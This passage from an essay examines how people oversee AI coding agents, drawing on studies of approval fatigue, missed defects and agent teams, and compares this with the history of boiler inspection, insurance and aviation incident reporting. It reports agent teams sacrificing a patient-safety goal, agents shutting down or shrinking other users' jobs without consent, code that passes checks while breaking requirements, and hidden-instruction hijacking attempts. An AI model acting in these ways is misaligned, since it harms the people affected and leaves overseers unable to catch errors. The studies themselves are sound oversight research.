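Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this predicament in industrial process control in *Ironies of Automation*, decades before coding agents existed. She argued that automation can expand the human operator's problems even when its designers meant to remove them. Designers automate what they can, usually the easy parts, and leave the rest to the operator. As Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains, the operator's remaining job is often to monitor the system and take over if it fails. But operators who no longer do the work lose practice at it and lose track of the current state of the process, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies that designers kept them to handle.

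The last row of the table is an extreme case of this. Someone who gets one question every 17 hours has plenty of time to answer it but may have little idea what the agent has been doing.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a related but separate problem, because it affects even people who know the work well and are looking at the output. It is also hard to distinguish from sensible reliance. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of what it sees. A person who has approved a hundred safe commands has good reason to expect the next one to be safe. To find out whether users are still checking, researchers have to plant errors and count how many the users catch.

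### Whether people catch the errors

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. At 200 requests an hour, a user would reach 50 in 15 minutes.

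Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have stopped 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it used the study to justify making the automated check the default from August 14, 2026. The testers had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

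Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and another model graded the harm.

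People give finished work more thought than permission requests, but they miss errors there too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the checks provided but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

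Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Skill at Python helped, with advanced programmers resolving 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents did not. This fits Bainbridge's concern about lost practice, since agents give people less reason to practice programming.

A better display of an agent's work does not necessarily help people judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, with 12 people in each, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer. The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the agent's work and built a new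 display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how much users like it.

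*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, output per active developer had roughly doubled, and the total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many requests to review.

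Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The percentages understate the change because the number of requests also grew. For every 100 requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

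Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Much of the lost review may never have caught anything important. Or reversals may be too crude a measure, since He and colleagues caution that they miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The figures on review are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they come from a single company that had an unlimited budget for AI tools and did not assign them at random. They do show that a company can keep its review process in name while people do much less of the reviewing.

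### When agents work in teams

The modes described so far assume one agent and one supervisor. Many systems now divide a job among several agents, and a supervisor might hope they will check each other.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight coders, all running the same model. In one task they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that caught 27 of them and treated no one else would cost $1,445 a patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the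 agents would sacrifice.

Teams of agents can give up far more safety than single agents do. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, a team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and small for the other two. But when the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

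The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists know from studies of bystanders who leave an emergency to each other. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did, they were more likely to treat the problem as someone else's. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this mechanism was weaker in the recommender task, and the researchers relied on another model to identify these behaviours in the transcripts.

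Mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, with a safety lead, a coder who was accountable for the whole system and could change any file in it. With both, teams on the sepsis task did about as well as single agents. All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedy may not work with other companies' models.

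When agents serve different people, each user sees only their own agent, and nobody supervises the shared result. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested such agents in four simulated settings, using models from three developers. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, but when each researcher had their own agent and the agents could message each other, the group achieved 30%. Larger groups often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. Agents running OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent.

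Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every group size. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, firmer instructions were enough. Teams running Opus 5 at first booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one in 70.5% of cases. The researchers then told every agent not to put urgent patients off with an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The figure rose to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions. Giving agents a clearer duty worked in both studies, where more conversation between them was not enough.

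### What European law requires of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in areas such as employment and credit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The page lists December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates when the duty takes effect for different kinds of system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override it or bring it to a safe halt. In the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, DATUREX's copy of the text requires two competent people to confirm a match separately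 before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in fields such as law enforcement.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that rules of this kind assign people a task they cannot currently perform. The rules list what an overseer must be able to do, but barely address whether anyone can do it at each decision, hour after hour. Long use of a reliable system weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that are easier to approve and harder to check.

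The duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks especially weak. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, and they still missed most of the defects. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers and dealing poorly with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Adding a second overseer helps only modestly. If two people each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and their lapses were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%.

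This argument has limits, since ordinary coding agents are not usually high-risk systems under the Act, and someone confirming a single biometric match has more time and a clearer question than a programmer with a queue of commands. The word "effectively" also allows a stricter reading of Article 14, under which a provider would have to show that overseers actually catch errors when they use its system.

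### Designing for oversight

Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to improve oversight. They want developers to have people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and to group related actions so that users can review them together. They want employers to rotate staff, have them do some work unaided, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The paper collects these ideas from earlier research on automation and adds a few new ones, but does not test them on AI agents.

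Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. Planted errors also look promising. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that holds up, a visible failure makes people more attentive, but only briefly, so an employer would have to plant errors often. The groups were small, however, and exposure to a visible failure made no difference to the overall rate at which participants resolved silent defects.

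Feedback may help for longer. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could account for some of the increase, because the study had no comparison group without feedback. Participants also remained as confident as before when they were wrong.

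The case for sandboxes is the strongest, because limiting what an agent can reach works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 attempts to hijack its newer models with hidden instructions succeeded while the automated check was on. After reading Anthropic's results, Willison wanted more independent confirmation and decided to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

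## Inspection, insurance and technical codes: the steam boiler

French officials in the 1820s treated steam boilers much as developers now treat an AI agent in a sandbox. They required walls much thicker than the pressure made necessary and a safety valve that workers could not reach. The British government left factory owners to manage their own boilers, and from 1859 many owners paid an insurance company to inspect the boilers. The United States regulated steamboats first, and in 1914 American engineers published a code for stationary boilers that the states later wrote into law.

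A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) reports that explosions were rare in the eighteenth century, when pressures seldom exceeded 10 pounds per square inch. After 1800 engineers began to build boilers that worked above 30 pounds. These burned less coal, but few of the people who ran them understood them. Some stokers put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. British records, which are incomplete for the early years, show three deaths from explosions in the first decade of the century and 710 in the 1860s.

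### A French formula for the thickness of a boiler

In 1823 the French interior minister, who had heard of explosions in England and the United States, banned high-pressure steam engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the Academy's commission proposed putting one safety valve out of the workers' reach and fitting the boiler with two plates of a special alloy that would melt and let the steam out if it grew too hot. In each département a mining engineer stamped these devices and inspected every boiler once a year, from the outside only.

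An official circular of 1828 added a formula for the wall, which Fressoz believes was the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. One atmosphere comes off because the outside air pushes back. For a boiler one metre across that works at five atmospheres:

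t = 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres

The first 7.2 millimetres depend on the pressure and the diameter, since both increase the stress in the metal. The other 3 millimetres are a fixed allowance. At this pressure, the stress in a plate 7.2 millimetres thick would be about 28 newtons per square millimetre, roughly a tenth of what wrought iron could bear. The French wanted this tenfold margin because they expected boilers to wear and did not plan to examine them closely. British engineers later recommended a margin of five.

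French users soon found faults in the rules. The industrial society of Mulhouse refused to apply them strictly, partly because nobody could check whether a locked valve had stuck. According to an 1830 manual, compliance protected owners legally even though most accidents came from poor maintenance. Manufacturers also blamed the rules for holding back French industry, but the evidence for this is weak. In 1860 French boiler makers said that their British rivals were 30 to 40 per cent cheaper because materials cost less in Britain and workshops there were larger and better equipped. Fressoz thinks the rules may even have helped Julien Belleville's water-tube boiler, because the formula required far less metal for narrow tubes than for a wide drum.

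### Why British owners paid for inspection

In 1854 the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn began to recruit factory owners for an association that would inspect their boilers. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". According to Bartrip, Fairbairn's group invited 635 steam users, and 271 had enrolled by January 1855. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. In return, an engineer visited regularly, five times a year by Fressoz's account, and advised them on saving coal.

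The association covered fewer than 2,000 boilers throughout the 1860s, largely because it offered no insurance. Fairbairn thought compensation would make owners careless. But without insurance, an owner bore the whole loss if his boiler burst after the association had inspected it. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to found a company that sold inspection and insurance together, and by 1865 it covered more than 10,000 boilers. The association gave way in 1864 and offered a guarantee that was effectively insurance.

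The new company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it. Its engineers came five times a year, and on one visit they examined the boiler from the inside. They recorded how corrosion had progressed since the last visit and proposed repairs. The premium depended on the boiler's size and, above all, its age. Owners paid more for older boilers because the insurers believed that explosions resulted more from wear than from bad design.

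At these prices, 10,000 boilers would bring in £8,500 for inspection and £1,500 for insurance. Fressoz puts explosions at about two a year per 10,000 insured boilers, so the company could pay out £750 on each explosion before the insurance lost money. Many owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get the cheap inspection.

Boiler insurers often had only small sums at risk, which complicates the usual explanation that insurers make things safer because their own money is at stake. Bartrip reports that insurers sometimes did not think a boiler insured for so little was worth inspecting. They also had little financial reason to prevent deaths and injuries, because for much of the century the law discouraged insurance against harm to the public. The companies mainly sold inspection, and the insurance made owners willing to buy it.

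### Whether the insurers made boilers safer

In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France, three times the rate among insured British boilers. Fressoz also gives yearly figures for four countries in 1882–92. The last column shows deaths per explosion, calculated from those figures.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
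|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.45 |

Fressoz credits the insurers with bringing the British rate down. However, careful owners may have been more likely to insure, as a witness suggested to a parliamentary committee in 1870. Insurers could also refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler, but they could not order its owner to stop using it. The chairman of one company knew of boilers that stayed in use after the company dropped them, sometimes with disastrous results. Dropping these boilers improved the record of insured boilers without making anyone safer.

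The national rate is a better test, because moving a bad boiler from one list to another does not change the total. Suppose that insurers covered a fifth of British boilers in the 1860s, a generous estimate. If insured boilers exploded at a rate of 2 and the national rate was 6, the rate for uninsured boilers was 7. By the 1880s insurers covered about half the boilers. If the two rates had stayed the same and inspection accounted for the whole difference between them, the national rate would have fallen to 4.5. If insurance had only sorted careful owners from careless ones, and nothing else had changed, it would have stayed at 6.

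Fressoz's figure of 4.9 is close to the first prediction. But Bartrip's tables show an average of 39 explosions a year in 1882–85, which gives a rate of about 3.3 if there were 120,000 boilers, as insurers estimated. Nobody had counted the boilers, so either figure could be wrong. The lower one would allow for other causes, and there were several. Mild steel began to replace wrought iron in 1865, machine riveting became normal in the 1870s, and an Act of 1880 made employers liable for more of the injuries to their workers.

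Inspection by insurers therefore probably prevented explosions, though fewer than the threefold gap suggests. France had nearly the same explosion rate as Britain with fewer and more superficial visits, although its explosions killed about twice as many people per boiler in use. Germany did better than either, which Fressoz's comparison of French standards with British insurance does not explain. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had sold a similar service since 1867. Fressoz says it attracted too few customers to reduce the national risk, which he attributes partly to remote sawmills with poor machinery and little supervision.

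### American steamboats and the Act of 1852

American regulation began on the rivers, where explosions killed passengers as well as crew. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains, their laws covered only travel within each state. Congress acted in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The new law had federal judges appoint inspectors but gave no criteria for a safe boiler. An inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, which created a conflict of interest, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

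The Act the U.S. Congress passed in 1852 was much more specific. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, so a boiler allowed to work at 110 pounds per square inch was tested at 165. They could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's control. Each boiler had to have a reliable supply of water, even when the boat was not moving, and be fitted with alloys that would melt if it overheated. The Act also required engineers and pilots to hold licences.

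The Act set its 110-pound limit for a boiler 42 inches across with iron plates a quarter of an inch (about 6 millimetres) thick. The French formula would have required plates more than 17 millimetres thick at that pressure. American inspectors relied on a yearly test to find weak boilers, rather than on the extra thickness the French had required.

In 1966 the historian John Burke described these laws as steps away from a failed unregulated system. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, disputed this with new estimates of travel on the western rivers, measured in person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried for one mile). Multiplying their rates by the distance travelled also gives the number of explosions.

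| Years | Explosions per million person-miles, yearly average | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.0445 | 3 |
| 1833–37 | 0.0225 | 9 |
| 1843–47 | 0.0098 | 10 |
| 1848–52 | 0.0082 | 14 |
| 1853–60 | 0.0023 | 6 |

Both accounts fit part of this table. Newspaper readers saw explosions become more common until 1852 because traffic grew faster than boats became safer. Over the same period, a traveller's risk per journey fell by about four-fifths. It fell by nearly three-quarters again once the Act was in force.

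Langlois and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the 1852 Act from the existing trend. They estimated how explosions per person-mile varied with time, the average age of the fleet, crowding on board and whether the Act was in force. With the other factors held constant, the Act was associated with about 65 per cent fewer explosions and 83 per cent fewer deaths. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. When they tested false start dates of 1848 and 1850 for the later Act, the effect disappeared, which supports linking the fall to the Act itself.

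They also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the Act. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, against an actual 0.0022. For 1860 it was 0.0037, against an actual 0.0022. On the projected trend, boats would have reached the actual 1853 rate in about 1864, so the Act seems to have brought the improvement forward by roughly a decade. This estimate is rough because the data include only 47 explosions after the Act.

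Other changes came at nearly the same time as the law. Most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that fed the boiler water ran off the main shaft and stopped with the boat while the fire kept burning. In the years before 1852, many owners fitted a separate "doctor" pump that worked when the boat stood still. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850. The regression cannot fully separate the effects of these devices from those of the law, and the law also required a continuous water supply.

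Langlois and colleagues suggest that publicly funded research may have mattered more than regulation. In 1830 the Treasury gave the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia what historians regard as the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 its team burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories. Many people believed, for example, that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into high-pressure steam and burst it. The experiments showed that adding the water lowered the pressure, and that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

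These findings were useful, but the regression did not measure their effect. The Institute published its report in its journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and confusion about the causes persisted. The Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in an 1849 report, of which 10,000 copies were printed. If that is when the findings reached steamboat operators, they arrived just before the Act, and their effect is very hard to separate from the Act's.

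Research did not always produce a device that worked. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, which grew out of the same line of experiments and used a melting alloy to warn the engineer of danger. The Treasury had it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The guards apparently worked badly, and engineers who called them "intolerable nuisances" ended their use by the early 1860s.

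Enforcement remained local and failed badly in 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with a poorly patched boiler and far too many passengers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, puts the deaths at over 1,700. In 1871 Congress set up a central inspection service with uniform qualifications for its inspectors.

### An engineers' code becomes law

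None of this covered the boilers in American factories. By 1890 the country had about 100,000 boilers, and *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 exploded in the 1880s. ASME discussed uniform boiler tests as early as 1885. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short document on pressure limits, plugs and rivets, which the state legislature endorsed.

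ASME began work on a general code in 1911 and completed the first edition in 1914. Some boiler makers objected to limits on pressure, and railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

ASME was a private society, so its boiler code became binding only where a state passed a law requiring boilers to meet it. This arrangement suited a period when the federal government was reluctant to write rules for industry, and it left revision to engineers who knew the subject. According to ASME, the code grew from 114 small pages to over 16,000 large ones by 2001, more than 800 volunteers maintain it, and 49 states and every Canadian province have now adopted parts of it.

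It is much less clear how many explosions the code prevented. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to it "outstanding" but gives no explosion rates for the years before and after 1914. The American rate of 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers in 1882–92 is a possible baseline, but better steel and wider insurance could also have contributed to any later decline. States adopted the code at different times, so the best test would compare explosion rates between early and late adopters. ASME's histories do not include this comparison.

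### What the installed base explains

France had about 200 steam engines when it set its first standard in 1823. Britain already had thousands of boilers in 1817, when Parliament rejected a bill to impose a standard on steamboats. Fressoz argues that the British could not easily have applied a new rule to all existing boilers, and that exempting the old ones would have given their owners an unfair advantage. On this view, France's later industrialisation made it possible to regulate in 1823, because there were few existing engines to bring under the rule or exempt.

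The argument works well for the 1820s, but less well for the rest of the century. Parliament and the U.S. Congress both regulated boilers on passenger steamships in the early 1850s, when many were in use. Congress's 1852 Act let inspectors depart from the pressure rules for an existing boiler if the boiler was safe and the rules would be unjust, but they had to give the reason on the certificate. Such exceptions could not last long, because the average western steamboat was about three and a half years old. But a factory boiler could stay in service long enough for its age to become the main factor in its insurance premium.

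Bartrip puts more weight on politics. No influential group consistently wanted the British government to inspect factory boilers. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each said the job belonged to the other. When MPs proposed compulsory inspection in 1869, an insurer's board members travelled to London to lobby against it. The parliamentary committee that examined the question in 1870–71 recommended against compulsion, and its chairman also sat on the committee of Fairbairn's association. The law that finally passed in 1882 required owners to report explosions and allowed officials to investigate them, but did not require anyone to inspect a boiler beforehand. The private inspectors helped prevent explosions, but they almost certainly delayed a public system that would have reached the owners they missed.

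An early start did not protect the French standard either. By the 1860s France had about 25,000 steam engines, and their owners had become a powerful interest group. In January 1865 they pressured the government into abolishing the thickness formula and the yearly official inspection. An 1880 decree made inspection compulsory again, both internal and external, but did not specify who should do it. A rule is easier to introduce when few machines are in use, but the industry that grows up under it may become strong enough to remove it.

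### What insurers can do for AI

The American boiler insurer HSB, now owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance in March 2026. *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports that the insurance covers injury, property damage and claims over AI-generated advertising and social media posts. HSB says it fills gaps in coverage that other insurers have recently opened.

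Those gaps come from new exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a business's general liability policy. A narrower form removes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to products and completed work (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The insurer Berkley goes further and excludes any claim that arises from the use of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

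The forms are optional, and most businesses' cover is still uncertain. *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports an estimate by the insurance broker Aon that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. A business may learn whether it is covered only when it makes a claim. Dedicated policies are clearer, but EconoFact finds that most are narrow and that older policies may already have covered many of the same risks.

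Boilers were close to an ideal risk for an insurer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss. An explosion in Leeds did not make one in Bolton more likely, and the damage seldom spread far beyond the factory and its neighbours. A fault in a widely used AI model, by contrast, could cause losses for thousands of policyholders in the same week.

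Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario in which one severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so benefits from concern about the risk. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, so covering $100 billion would take 2,000 policies paid in full. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, and insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the losses.

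Insurers are better placed to deal with smaller, more frequent errors. Before issuing a policy, they often run simulations to estimate how often a system fails, which amounts to an informal audit. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that lower premiums can reward good practices until they become industry standards. HSB says this happened with its boiler specifications. The British companies, however, got their results from repeated visits. Boilers corroded slowly between visits, but a developer can change the model behind a product overnight, so a single test before the policy begins would soon be out of date.

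Insurers also need a record of losses to set a fair price, and the record for AI is thin. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI, the customers HSB wants to insure, barely appear. Boiler insurers had the same need and met it partly by publishing their cases. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) summarizes the cases that his employer, a Midlands insurance company, had collected.

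Exclusions make it harder to build such a record, because an insurer that refuses AI claims learns nothing from them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls this a market exit with "no clear path to re-entry". Silent cover adds little to the record if insurers do not separate AI losses from other losses. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer did so. Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has an interest in opposing exclusions.

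*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that policy limits and exclusions leave the economy largely uninsured against a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and that compulsory cover would be the biggest change from present practice. In the 1880s, British trade unions backed bills to make boiler inspection or insurance compulsory, which would have reached the careless owners who stayed out of the voluntary system. The bills failed, largely because the private inspection and insurance bodies opposed them. Compulsory AI insurance could reach careless companies in the same way, but insurers would first have to price a kind of loss that has not yet happened.

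## Incident reporting and accident investigation

Boiler insurers learned mainly from boilers that had burst. Since 1976, American aviation has also gathered reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The government set up this system after a crash that killed 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake in the same place and survived.

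### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, strong crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, to divert to Dulles. The controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 when it was 44 nautical miles out. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that applied only closer to the airport. A few minutes later he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for an earlier stretch of the route, but he decided the clearance allowed him to go lower. The controller assumed the pilots were responsible for staying clear of the ground. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet.

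The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the flight partly from the cockpit recording. Its report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), also describes the earlier near miss. In October 1974 a crew from another airline had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out on the same approach and landed safely. *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) identifies the airline as United and adds that the crew discovered their mistake only after landing. The crew told United, which had started an anonymous reporting programme that January, and the airline warned its own pilots.

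The NTSB found that the airline did contact FAA staff at the Dulles tower, although the usual account is that the warning went no further because no channel existed. The airline's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport. Several company pilots then read the chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to make a recommendation to the FAA. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 that the ambiguity in such clearances could be disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December but cancelled it the following June.

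The regulator had heard about the problem, but nobody had the job of compiling such reports and warning every airline. Many unsafe conditions also went unreported. Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet because they feared punishment.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In May 1975 the FAA opened a reporting programme. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union objected to sending reports to the agency that could suspend a pilot's licence. The union proposed sending them to NASA, which already employed researchers on human error and had no power over pilots. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and NASA agreed to run it, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

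*NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes how NASA handles a report. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form, with their name and telephone number on a detachable strip. Two experts read the form within three days, and if they find a hazard that needs quick action, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. Staff then match the report with any others about the same event and classify it. They return the strip to the sender as proof of filing and keep no record of the name. They also remove anything in the text that might identify a person or company, and replace some airports with "ZZZ". The anonymous version can then go into a public database, though according to AOPA only about 7 per cent of reports appear online.

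One alert concerned a solar power plant in the California desert that the FAA had approved. Pilots had reported that its mirrors were blinding them. The alert also went to the state's energy commission, and the operator then repositioned the mirrors.

By its fiftieth anniversary, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Most reports that don't lead to an alert are used for research, training and a monthly newsletter.

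NASA describes its Aviation Safety Reporting System as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. Nobody has to file a report, and NASA protects the identity of anyone who does and has no power to discipline them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows incompetence, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. The FAA may not use the report as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

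This immunity is useful to the FAA because it mostly forgives mistakes that the agency would otherwise never have learned about. People also report for other reasons, since AOPA says about 42 per cent of reports don't involve broken rules.

### Investigators who cannot punish

After an aviation accident, NTSB investigators examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, question witnesses at public hearings and publish a probable cause. They can't fine an airline, and the FAA can reject their recommendations.

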